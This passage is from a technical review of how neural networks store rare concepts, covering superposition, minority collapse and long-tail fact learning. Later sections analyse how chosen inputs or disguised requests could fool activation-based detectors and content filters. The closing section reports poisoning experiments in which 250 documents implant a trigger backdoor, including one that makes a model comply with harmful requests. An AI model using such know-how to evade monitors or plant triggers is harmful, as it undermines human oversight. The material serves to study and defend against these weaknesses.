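The overlap adds an expected squared error of c²pⱼ to the reading of i and c²pᵢ to the reading of j, for a total of c²(pᵢ + pⱼ). If the network didn't store i at all, it would always read i as zero, with an expected squared error of pᵢ. Storing i therefore reduces the total error only if pᵢ exceeds c²(pᵢ + pⱼ). The benefit shrinks as i becomes rarer, but most of the added error comes from false readings of i when j occurs, and that part stays the same. If i is a thousand times rarer than j, storing it reduces the total error only if the overlap is below about 0.03.

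The condition is much harder to meet with many features. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, directions spread as evenly as possible have an average squared overlap of about 1/m. If 100 features are active at a time in a layer with 10,000 dimensions, the error in reading any one of them is about 100/10,000, or 0.01. The benefit of storing a feature that occurs once in a million inputs is only 0.000001, so a network with only linear readouts would never store it. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' finding that linear toy models never represent more features than they have dimensions.

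A ReLU prevents most of this harm. If the overlap is negative, feature j pushes the reading of i below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. If the overlap is positive but small, a negative bias can still bring the reading below zero. The bias also weakens the reading when i is present, but slightly longer vectors in the toy models compensate.

For a negative overlap, the remaining error arises only when both features occur at once. Each then reads 1 + c instead of 1, so the total cost is

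2c²pᵢpⱼ

This penalty and the benefit pᵢ are now both proportional to the frequency of i. For an opposite pair (c = −1), the benefit of storing i exceeds the penalty whenever pⱼ is below one half, however rare i is.

Rarity still matters because an m-dimensional space has room for at most 2m directions with no positive overlaps. Beyond that number, the network needs biases to filter out positive interference, and these biases also weaken the signals of common features. This explains the switch in the five-feature experiment. Two dimensions can hold four features without positive overlaps, and the benefit of representing the fifth outweighed this weakening only while the fifth was frequent enough.

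Training should also favor overlaps between features whose product pᵢpⱼ is small. If some features can have a dimension to themselves, they should be the most common ones, and the rarest should share with one another. If every feature has to share, a common feature should have a rare partner. Take two features that each occur in a tenth of inputs and two that each occur in a thousandth, stored as two opposite pairs. Pairing common with common and rare with rare adds about 0.02 to the loss, while pairing each common feature with a rare one adds 0.0004. The second arrangement harms the rare features more, because each of them vanishes in a tenth of the inputs where it occurs, compared with a thousandth for its common partner.

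Features that never occur together can point in opposite directions at no cost. Elhage and colleagues confirmed that training places them this way.

### When frequencies follow a long tail

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained the same kind of toy model on up to 10,240 independent features whose frequencies fell with rank. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. With enough ordinary weight decay, the network stored roughly the m most frequent features and ignored the rest, and the loss was nearly proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. When they replaced weight decay with a rule that pushed every vector towards length one, the network stored all the features and reached a lower loss at the same width.

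Weight decay probably affects rare features most because it shrinks every vector at the same rate, while only inputs that contain a feature push its vector to grow back.

Even when the network stored every feature, the rarer ones overlapped more. The more frequent features, up to about m²/2 of them, had vectors slightly longer than one and a mean squared overlap of about 1/m, close to the theoretical minimum. The rarer features had shorter vectors. In some models their mean squared overlap was around 1 and hardly fell as the layer grew wider, which means that they lay along nearly the same line. Two features on one line can point in opposite directions, and a ReLU can then separate them. A third must point almost the same way as one of the first two, so those two are nearly merged. As the earlier argument predicts, the rarest features shared mostly with one another.

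Liu and colleagues then examined language models from four families, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the final output matrix as the feature's vector. No vector had length zero, and the mean squared overlap between vectors fell roughly as 1/m, so they concluded that language models store all their tokens in superposition.

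This is only weak evidence that language models keep rare concepts. The vocabularies were smaller than m²/2, so every token could have been among the well-separated features, but a model may have to represent far more concepts than there are tokens. A rare token's vector may also serve mainly to keep the model from predicting that token. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that the usual training loss is lower when an unimportant token has a vector with negative overlaps than when it has no vector.

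### Correlated features

Features in real data are rarely independent. "Christmas" tends to appear near "December", and the name of a poison near its symptoms. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues learned to place features that occurred together at right angles to each other when there was room. The models placed these features side by side when there was less room, and merged them when there was even less, storing the sum of the two features and discarding the difference.

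This merging was less likely when features were sparse, meaning that they occurred in few inputs. When the team represented three such pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged if each feature occurred in fewer than about 5 percent of inputs, but all three merged at about 25 percent. All six features were equally common in each test, so the result applies to sparsity in general and doesn't show what happens to a rare feature alongside a common one.

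In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the artificial features with words. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words such as "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained ReLU toy models to rebuild these lists.

In a model with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words shared dimensions, but a linear decoder could still read them at a threshold of 0.5. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. This fits the formula for Rᵢ², in which interference harms the linear readout of a rare feature most. Prieto and colleagues do not classify the other 5,405 words. By their definitions, each of these words either overlapped with no other word or could not be read to the threshold. At most 800 words can have directions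 at right angles to all the others, so the model probably read most of the 5,405 poorly. If so, it lost about half of its vocabulary to some degree, even though every word in that vocabulary is among the 10,000 most common in the collection.

The experiment also showed that interference can help. If "December" and "Christmas" usually appear together, a positive overlap lets "December" strengthen the reading of "Christmas", and a negative bias keeps that reading at zero when "December" appears without "Christmas". When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the model gave it a reading of about 0.2 instead of 1, but the surrounding words improved the reading in 81 percent of the passages that contained it. For "Beatles", the model explained almost none of the variance when the word stood alone, but more than half in ordinary passages. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure found in reports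 on storms, context helped in every passage, but the model could not reconstruct the word in an unusual passage.

When a network identifies a rare concept this way, it relies on the concepts that usually appear with it. If a nerve agent appears mostly in text about chemical weapons, a layer may represent it well there but poorly in a request disguised as a question about gardening. Prieto and colleagues did not test this, and a language model can also use the word itself and its position to identify a name. If the effect does occur, tests that use typical examples of a dangerous concept would overestimate how well the layer represents it in disguised requests.

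Correlation can also make a poorly stored concept look well stored. Words for which the model explained less than 30 percent of the variance still lay close to related words on a map of the learned vectors. In a model with 200 dimensions, terms from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups, although the model only partly reconstructed many of the terms. Such a layer may record that a passage contains a medical term but little about which one. The map alone would not reveal this partial merging.

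### How rare can a stored feature be and still be detectable?

Suppose a layer has 10,000 dimensions and stores every feature as a random direction of length one. Each input activates 100 features with a value of 1. A detector for one feature projects the activations onto that feature's direction and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 0.5.

Two random directions in this space have a typical overlap of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The overlaps of 100 active features have random signs, so they add up to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. If the feature is absent, the noise has to reach five standard deviations to cause a false alarm, which happens about 3 times in 10 million inputs. If the feature is present, the reading is about 1, so the detector almost never misses it.

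If a feature occurs once in a million inputs, a million inputs produce on average one true alarm and about 0.29 false alarms from noise. The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is about 78 percent. If the feature occurs once in a billion inputs, a billion inputs produce on average one true alarm and about 290 false ones, so the precision is about 0.3 percent. The network stores the feature equally well in both cases, with a vector of the same length and the same amount of interference.

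A higher threshold can solve the problem if the noise is low enough, as the table shows.

| Active features | Frequency of the target | Threshold | Share of real cases missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.5 | Almost none | 78% |
| 100 | 1 in a billion | 0.5 | Almost none | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1 in a billion | 0.7 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 1 in a million | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
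| 300 | 1 in a million | 0.9 | 28% | 88% |

With 100 active features, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 makes even the one-in-a-billion feature detectable while missing almost no real cases. With 300 active features, a detector for a feature a thousand times more common either raises a great many false alarms or misses more than a quarter of the real cases. The number of features active at once can therefore matter more than the rarity of the target.

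A better arrangement of directions would not reduce the noise much, because the average overlap of 0.01 is already close to the lowest possible when features greatly outnumber dimensions. A nonlinear decoder that estimates all the active features together, or a detector that combines several layers, could do better.

#### Correlations make the noise less predictable

The estimate assumes that the target's overlaps with the active features are as likely to be negative as positive. If related features have similar directions, that assumption fails in the passages where a false alarm is most likely. Suppose that in texts about chemistry, the target's overlaps with the 100 active features average 0.004 instead of zero. Together they raise the reading by 0.4, and ordinary noise then pushes it over the threshold of 0.5 in about 16 percent of those texts.

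A single similar feature can do as much damage. Suppose the feature for a pesticide that appears once in ten thousand inputs has an overlap of 0.6 with the feature for a nerve agent that appears once in a million. A mention of the pesticide then gives an average nerve-agent reading of 0.6, and about 84 percent of mentions set off the alarm. This would produce about 84 false alarms for each true one, a precision of about 1 percent.

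Training can also arrange correlated features so that they interfere less than they would if their directions were random. In a toy model with ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always occurred together, Elhage and colleagues found that the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so nearly all the interference was between sets. If a real network had such an arrangement, a detector for a chemical could work better in texts about chemistry than the estimate for random directions suggests.

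#### Chosen inputs

Shi and colleagues bound the worst-case interference between features. If at most k features are active, with values no larger than 1, and no two features' unit-length directions overlap by more than μ, the interference is at most kμ. Random interference grows only as the square root of k, because most of the overlaps cancel, but an attacker can prevent this cancellation by choosing features whose overlaps all have the same sign.

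If the layer in the illustration stores ten million features, the ten that overlap most with the target each have an overlap of about 0.05. Activating just those ten raises the reading by about 0.5, enough for a false alarm. When the target is present, activating the ten features with the most negative overlaps lowers the reading from 1 to about 0.5, so the detector misses the target about half the time. Real attackers have less control, because they would need to know the directions or find the right combination by trial and error, and they can activate features only by writing text that contains them.

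Elhage and colleagues measured a related weakness in their toy models by searching for the most damaging change to an input, limited to a tenth of the average input's size. The damage more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitate to say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition, since other explanations exist. Training the toy models against such attacks reduced superposition, but removing it entirely took attacks 80 percent as large as the input. Without superposition, a network has room for only as many features as it has dimensions, and the least frequent features would be among the first it dropped.

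## Can training make several rare classes indistinguishable?

The toy models merged features that occurred together when the layer had too little room for all of them. Rarity can also cause merging, even when the layer has a dimension for every concept. The clearest theoretical case is minority collapse, in which training on very unbalanced data gives several rare classes the same representation. The theory covers classifiers that assign each input to exactly one class, and most of the experiments use small image datasets.

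### A network reduced to its last layer

The last layer of a classifier holds one vector wₖ for each class. The inner product of this vector with the layer's input activation h is the score of class k, and the softmax function turns the K scores into probabilities. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) simplified everything below that layer by letting the activation of each training example be any vector, as if the lower layers could compute anything. They then minimised the average cross-entropy loss over the activations and class vectors together, with a cap on the average squared length of each set. The caps stand in for weight decay. Without them, the loss could always be reduced further by making the vectors longer.

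When all K classes have the same number of examples, the best solution is symmetric. Examples of the same class have identical activations, and the class vectors are as far apart as possible, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two. For ten classes, that is an angle of about 96 degrees.

Fang and colleagues then divided the classes into majority classes, with n_A examples each, and minority classes, with n_B examples each. The imbalance ratio is R = n_A/n_B. As R rises, the minority vectors turn towards one another, and at a finite ratio R₀ they become identical. Once R reaches R₀, the network gives all minority classes equal probabilities for any given input. Fang and colleagues found R₀ by solving the model numerically. Their proof covers only the limit as R goes to infinity.

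Minimising the loss favours merging rare classes because merging them raises the average loss very little. Take five majority and five minority classes with R = 1,000. A network that can't tell the minority classes apart has a loss of about log 5, or 1.6, on each minority example. Those examples make up a thousandth of the data, so the average loss rises by only about 0.0016. The loss falls more if the network uses its limited vector length to separate the majority classes from one another.

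Minority vectors also merged in real image classifiers. With a standard weight decay of 0.0005 and seven majority classes, those of a ResNet, a common type of image network, merged at R = 3,000 on pictures of clothing and at R = 5,000 on photographs of animals and vehicles. These conditions are extreme, since each minority class had only two clothing images or one photograph. In another type of network, the vectors merged at a lower ratio with a weight decay of 0.005 than with 0.0005.

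Fang and colleagues ran a test that is more informative about rare concepts. They kept five or six images per minority class and added majority images until each majority class had 1,000 times as many. Accuracy on new minority images fell, even though the minority data had not changed. Repeating the minority images during training raised this accuracy from 20 to 57 percent in one network, so the images contained information that the original training had not used.

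### The exact threshold

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived the point of collapse exactly. They replaced the caps with penalties, adding λ_W/2 times the squared lengths of all class vectors and λ_H/2 times the squared lengths of all activations to the average loss. With N training examples in total and λ = √(λ_W·λ_H), the minority classes merge when

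λ > √n_B / N

A short calculation gives the same condition. Suppose two minority classes have merged, and the network moves them slightly apart along an unused direction. It shifts their class vectors by +a and −a, and the activations of their examples by +b and −b. For each of the 2n_B examples, the score of the correct class rises by ab and that of the other class falls by ab, which lowers the loss on that example by about ab. The average loss therefore falls by

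2n_B·ab / N

The penalties rise by λ_W·a² + λ_H·n_B·b². The cheapest mix of a and b for a given product ab makes this equal to

2ab·λ√n_B

The separation lowers the total only if √n_B/N exceeds λ. The product ab cancels, so if a small separation doesn't lower the total, an even smaller one doesn't either. This is why the classes merge completely at a finite ratio instead of drawing closer. The majority classes affect the condition only through N.

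Hong and Ling's worked example has five majority classes, five minority classes with 100 examples each, and λ = 0.005. The threshold is N = 10/0.005 = 2,000 examples in total. The minority classes have 500 of these, leaving 300 for each majority class, so the minority classes should merge when majority classes are only three times as large. When Hong and Ling trained a ResNet on photographs with between 100 and 1,400 images per majority class, the minority classes merged at about the predicted point. The theory was less accurate about when all ten classes would merge. It predicted 1,392 images per majority class, but they merged at a smaller number.

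The ratio at which collapse occurs therefore depends on the training setup. It was 3 in Hong and Ling's experiment and in the thousands in the ResNet experiments of Fang and colleagues. Hong and Ling penalised the activations directly and switched off ordinary weight decay to match their theory, so their result shows that the formula works but is weak evidence about typical training.

Real data have classes of many sizes. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, give a threshold for each class separately, assuming that activations can't be negative, as is the case after a ReLU. Class k collapses when

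nₖ ≤ N²λ²·K/(K − 1)

Apart from the factor K/(K − 1), this is Hong and Ling's condition. The activations of every class below the cut-off size shrink to zero, so in a long tail all these classes merge. A probe on the layer can still detect that an input belongs to none of the larger classes, but no probe could recover which rare class the input belongs to.

### Without regularisation, the classes stay apart

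*Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) studies the same kind of model as the penalty shrinks towards zero. In that limit, the minority classes don't merge at any finite ratio. The best solution gives every class, however rare, the same margin between the score of the correct class and the scores of the others.

The minority vectors still draw closer together. When half of the K classes are rare, the formula that Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive for the cosine between two rare classes' vectors simplifies to

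cosine = (s − 2)/(s − 2 + K), with s = √((R + 1)/2)

For ten classes, the angle is 96 degrees at R = 1, 70 degrees at R = 100, 48 degrees at R = 1,000, and still about 10 degrees at R = 1,000,000.

This result is compatible with Hong and Ling's threshold. Multiplying their objective by N turns the average loss into a sum over examples and the penalty λ into Nλ, and the minority classes merge when Nλ exceeds √n_B. If the penalty on the summed loss stays fixed, adding majority examples does not affect whether the minority classes merge. Adding majority examples therefore merges them only through regularisation. In the worked case, λ stays fixed while training averages the loss over more examples, so the penalty grows relative to each example's loss until the classes merge.

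A network can also fail on rare classes without collapse. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained a ResNet on photographs, with 5,000 images in each of five classes and 50 in each of the other five. It labelled every training image from the rare classes correctly, which a collapsed network can't do. Yet it mislabelled 98.1 percent of new images from those classes, compared with 13.8 percent when the data were balanced. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to tell apart, the error at the same ratio was only 6.2 percent. Errors on rare classes therefore don't establish that the network has merged them, because it may have separated its few training examples by details that don't carry over to new ones.

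### Collapse in contrastive learning

Many networks learn representations without a final layer of class vectors. In contrastive learning, training pulls the representations of similar inputs together and pushes those of other inputs apart. Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, proved that minority collapse also occurs here. With one majority class and several equally rare ones, if the majority makes up at least 92.92 percent of the data, the widely used InfoNCE loss is lowest when all the rare classes are at one point, directly opposite the majority. This threshold is the same for any number of rare classes. With two, it means the majority class has about 26 times as many examples as each rare class.

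Reaching this figure guarantees collapse, but collapse can happen before then. Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet on 2,700 images of one class and 150 of each of two others, which are shares of 90, 5 and 5 percent. After training, the cosine between the two rare classes was at least 0.9999. With shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent, the cosine between the two smaller classes was about −0.05 or −0.21, depending on how training selected the inputs to push apart. With balanced classes, it would have been −0.5.

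The theory for this setup has no weight decay term, but it limits every representation to a length of at most one. An unregularised classifier can eventually give even the rarest classes a full margin by using longer vectors. The length limit prevents this, so separating the rare classes from one another competes directly with moving them away from the majority.

Whether rare classes merge can also depend on whether representations can have negative entries. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if they can't, and there are at least as many dimensions as classes, the best solution puts all the classes at right angles to one another, however unbalanced the data. No class can then point away from another, which removes the advantage of grouping the rare classes opposite the majority. The same restriction doesn't prevent collapse in Dang and colleagues' classifier, where the penalties can shrink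 the activations to zero.

### How far does this apply to language models?

A language model is also a classifier in one sense, because it chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary. But the exact results above all require roughly as many dimensions as classes, and a language model may have 50,000 or more tokens and only a few thousand dimensions. Nguyen and colleagues name this case as an open problem. Minority collapse, as now understood, results from limited vector length and uneven data, and nobody has an exact theory of what happens when dimensions are also scarce.

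Having many classes may even help keep the rare ones apart. Rare classes draw together, under the formula for the unregularised case, only when s is large compared with K. With 50,000 classes, half of them rare, and a ratio of a million, the angle between two rare vectors would still be about 89 degrees. The formula assumes enough dimensions for all the classes, so it shows only that imbalance by itself need not merge the rare ones.

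The thresholds for the regularised case don't transfer directly to large language models either. They describe the minimum of the total loss, which image classifiers approach by training on the same examples hundreds of times. Large language models train on most of their text only once or a few times. They also usually train with a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Because Adam enlarges small gradients, the decay doesn't necessarily outweigh the signal from a rare token as much as it would under plain gradient descent.

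Also unlike classes, most concepts don't exclude one another. A passage can be dishonest, in French and about chemistry all at once. Each of these features can help the model predict many different tokens, even though the training loss doesn't require the model to name any of them. If the text that follows mentions of two rare poisons differs at all, for example in the symptoms or antidotes it describes, representing the poisons differently can lower the loss.

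#### The vectors of rare tokens

Rare tokens are the closest thing in a language model to minority classes. Each token v has an output vector, and a training step with the usual loss changes it by

step size × (1 − p_v)·h when v is the next token

−step size × p_v·h when it isn't

Here p_v is the probability the model gave to v. At the start of training, a model with 50,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 1/50,000. If a token appears only once in a hundred million tokens of text, the pushes away from the activations of other contexts outweigh the pulls towards those of its own by about 2,000 to one. The pushes are almost the same for all such tokens, since they add up to the average activation with its sign reversed. If that average isn't zero, the vectors of rare tokens all drift in the same direction.

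Researchers call this representation degeneration. As in minority collapse, the common contexts determine where the rare vectors go, but degeneration starts early in training and doesn't need weight decay. The drift slows once the model gives these tokens very low probabilities.

The vectors can drift together without becoming identical, because each token starts from its own random vector and that difference remains until weight decay removes it. But the difference reflects nothing the model has learned about the token. This further weakens the evidence from the small average overlaps that Liu and colleagues measured. An average over the whole vocabulary can hide a cluster of rare tokens, and a rare token's vector can be distinct without being useful.

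Degeneration mainly affects whether a model can produce a rare token. Many models use a separate matrix for input, where a token's vector gets a gradient only when the token appears, so the drift doesn't affect it. If a model uses the same matrix for input and output, the drift changes the token's input vector too. A rare concept also may not have a rare token. The tokenizer usually splits the name of an obscure nerve agent into several pieces that also occur in common words, and the model has to combine them in its inner layers, where this mechanism doesn't apply.

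### Which safety-critical concepts could collapse?

A content filter comes closest to meeting the theory's conditions. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on a million messages, most of them on ordinary topics, with 400 examples for each of five harms such as chemical weapons, biological weapons and malware. By Hong and Ling's formula, the five harms merge if λ is above 20/1,000,000, or 0.00002. They used a λ of about 0.00003 in some of their experiments. The comparison is rough, because most developers don't penalise activations directly, but it shows that a few hundred examples don't guarantee a separate representation.

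Such a filter might still block harmful messages. Just beyond the threshold, the best solution separates the rare classes as a group from the common ones. The filter could therefore classify a message as harmful but be unable to distinguish a question about nerve agents from one about malware. That would matter if the developer wanted to alert different experts or apply a stricter rule to one harm. Under a heavier penalty, the theory also allows a solution in which inputs from the rare classes get a score of zero for every class, but Hong and Ling saw no strong sign of this in trained networks.

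The theory of minority collapse fits refusal training less well, because it concerns the best solution for a single fixed loss, and a language model has usually learned from a great deal of ordinary text before it is trained to refuse. That earlier training rewards telling nerve agents apart from malware, since articles about them continue differently. If the model then learns to answer requests about several rare dangers with the same refusal, the loss at that stage doesn't reward telling them apart, but refusal training would still have to erase a distinction the model has already learned.

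A backdoor trigger doesn't fit the pattern of minority collapse well. The loss rewards the network for producing a distinct output whenever the trigger appears, and there may be no other rare class for the trigger to merge with. In the poisoning experiments described earlier, the number of poisoned samples also mattered much more than their share of the data. In the worked case of minority collapse, by contrast, whether 100 examples per class were enough to keep the classes distinct depended on how much other data there was.

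Deception is not a class of this kind, because a lie can occur in any language and on any subject, and the next-token loss has no label for it. Two kinds of lie could still merge if the text that follows them never differs, but the cause would be the shared text rather than rarity, as with the associative memories whose inputs shared an output.

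## Do language models learn what they seldom see?

Studies give mixed evidence on whether language models learn rare content. Large models often fail on obscure facts that appear in dozens of their training documents, but 250 documents are enough to teach a model with 13 billion parameters to respond to a secret phrase.

### Facts in the long tail

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 percent of questions with about ten such documents and over 55 percent of questions with about 10,000. These counts overstate how often the model saw each fact, because only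 a third of a sample of 300 matching documents contained enough information to answer the question.

Two checks count against the explanation that questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the relevant article did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. The team also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, and both models did poorly on questions that had few.

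Performance improved with model size, but slowly. Extrapolating the trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The estimate assumes that only size changes, so it is a poor guide to current models, whose training data and methods also differ. Collecting more web text would probably help little, because the same facts were rare in all five text collections the team compared. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that scaling has raised average performance but failures on low-frequency knowledge persist.

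### How many parameters does a fact take?

Models might fail on rare facts because they lack the capacity to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by training models on invented biographies and calculating how much information each model must have stored to answer as well as it did. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when every fact appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter and puts the plausible range at 2 to 4.

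At these rates, about two dozen parameters can store a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer from the biographies, which together hold about 47 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Any large model therefore has room for a dangerous recipe, but whether training stores it depends on what else competes for that room.

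Competition from other text can greatly reduce what a model learns. When the team added seven tokens of junk text for every token of biography, the models stored only a twentieth as much about the people, although each biography still appeared 100 times. When each biography appeared 1,000 times, the junk text reduced the amount stored by a factor of only 1.3.

### A threshold for rare facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that this competition can produce a sharp cut-off. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters. When the biographies made up 25 percent of the text or less, the model learned almost none of them. Above 30 percent, accuracy rose steadily. When the team kept the biographies at 20 percent and trained the model for much longer, accuracy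 was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

The model had room for all of these biographies but used it for web text instead. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 140 million bits, and the biographies together need 15 million if each holds about 47.

The explanation treats training as packing a knapsack. Suppose a model can store M bits in total. One more bit about a fact that occurs with frequency f lowers the average loss by f. Spent on web text, the same bit lowers the loss by an amount that falls as the model grows, because a larger model has already stored the most useful patterns. If the lowest possible loss on web text is C + A·M^(−α), the gain from one more bit is αA/M^(1+α). When the facts are a small part of the data, the model should therefore store a fact only if

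f > αA / M^(1+α)

This is the same kind of cut-off that Scherlis and colleagues derived for features, except that here web text determines the value of λ. Facts below the threshold get no capacity, so the model can only guess from general patterns. It would give the same kind of plausible answer about any person below the threshold, which looks like merging from the outside even though the model has stored nothing about any of these people.

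Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent 1 + α of about 1.28 from how loss on web text falls with model size. They measured 1.15 using 10,000 biographies of varying frequency. The measured exponent means that a fact must be at least 14 times as common for a model a tenth the size to learn it. Real facts followed a similar pattern in three families of open models (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2). The larger the model, the less popular a topic could be on Wikipedia before accuracy dropped below 60 percent.

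The threshold is a share of the training text, so the number of mentions a fact needs depends on how much text there is. If a developer increases the text in proportion to model size, the number of mentions needed falls by only about 30 percent for each tenfold increase in size. If the developer trains a model of the same size on ten times as much text, the fact needs about ten times as many mentions.

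A language model can learn more facts when others are removed from its training data. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies when these were a small part of its data. Gu and colleagues then deleted half of the biographies and showed the rest twice as often. The model answered correctly for about 37 percent of the original set, or three quarters of the biographies that remained. When they kept 62.5 percent of the biographies instead, each one was again too rare, and accuracy fell to near zero.

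Smaller models thus lose the rarest facts first, at least when developers train them at that size from the start. Developers also shrink finished models by storing each parameter with fewer bits. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, rounding parameters to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding to 4 bits cut the stored knowledge from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. All the facts in that test were equally common, so it doesn't show whether rounding removes rare facts first. The knapsack argument doesn't imply that it does, because rounding doesn't reallocate capacity to minimise the loss.

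### Rare facts can be known but hard to read

A model may know a rare fact without representing it in the linear form that most interpretability tools assume. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they looked for a single linear map that takes the model's activation for the subject, s, to its activation for the answer, o:

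o ≈ Ws + b

They estimated W and b from eight examples and tested whether the map described how the model works by using it to edit activations. For example, they edited the activation for Miles Davis to try to make the model say he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They counted a relation as nearly perfectly linear if more than 90 percent of such edits worked.

The edits tended to succeed more often when a subject and its answer had appeared together more often in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. Relations consistently passed the 90 percent mark once their pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It made little difference whether the model reached that count early or late in training.

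Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, far below the previous counts. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84 percent of the time when the prompt included five examples, but only 44 percent of the edits worked. The model had learned most of these facts, but no single linear map captured how it recalled them. An auditor who relied on such maps would underestimate how much the model had learned about rare subjects.

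These figures are averages over whole relations in three models, and a map from subjects to answers is not the same as a direction for one concept. But there is also some evidence that directions become clearer the more often a concept appears in training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained tiny transformers in which twelve features shared four dimensions. The directions of features with little training data overlapped more with those of other features, and this overlap fell towards the average as the team added data.

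The same team then trained versions of OLMo-1B on filtered web text with between 0 and 25 percent extra text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The model trained without 4chan text still represented toxicity, but less distinctly. Linear probes for toxic language were about one percentage point less accurate in that model than in the one with the most 4chan text, and the gap was larger among the parts of the network that represented toxicity best. Of the 50 tokens closest to the probe's direction, about 6 were toxic in the model without 4chan text and 11 in the model with it.

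### Two hundred and fifty documents

The strongest evidence that models can learn rare items comes from backdoors. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The backdoor was a trigger phrase meant to make a model produce gibberish, which the team could measure without further training.

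The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so the largest model learned the trigger from a share about one-twentieth as large. For the two smallest sizes, halving or doubling the amount of clean text made little difference.

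Other backdoors behaved similarly. The team resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model rarely switched after a phrase that merely resembled the trigger, so it had not merged the two. The team also fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples were needed to create the backdoor.

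### Why can a trigger succeed where facts fail?

The number of appearances doesn't explain the difference by itself. The table sets the results side by side.

| What the model had to learn | Appearances in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The constellations of stars (Merullo and colleagues) | About 21 each | 84% correct with examples in the prompt |
| Trivia facts (Kandpal and colleagues) | About 10 matching documents each | 25% correct |
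| Trivia facts (Kandpal and colleagues) | About 10,000 matching documents each | Over 55% correct |
| One trigger (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*) | 250 documents | Works at every size |
| 320,000 biographies within web text (Gu and colleagues) | About 3,000 each | Almost none correct |

#### One association or many

The trigger documents all repeat the same association, whereas the biographies cover 320,000 people. When the biographies made up 20 percent of the training text, each person accounted for about 0.00006 percent of it. The trigger's share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text was more than twice that, and the model was almost 190 times larger. If the power law of Gu and colleagues holds at that size, the threshold in such a model is about 400 times lower. The trigger would then have exceeded it by a factor of several hundred, so by this measure it was not especially rare.

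By the same estimate, 100 documents is also far above the threshold, yet 100 documents failed, so capacity can't be the cause. More likely, the model had not received enough updates, since its progress on an item depends on how often the item has appeared, as the earlier analysis of optimisers showed. The poisoning experiments offer slight evidence for this. When many poisoned samples fell into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because it took fewer separate steps on poisoned data.

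A model can thus fail to learn an item because the item makes up too small a share of the training text to be allocated capacity, or because it has appeared too few times so far. Training on more text with the same mix would help in the second case but barely in the first.

#### Loss per example

The knapsack argument depends on every stored bit reducing the loss by about the same amount each time its fact comes up. Learning a trigger can reduce the loss far more. A person's employer affects the prediction of a few tokens, but a trigger that changes the language or makes the text incoherent affects every token after it. A model that has not learned the trigger predicts all of that text badly, so each poisoned example produces a large error and a large update. Learning one simple rule removes most of that error.

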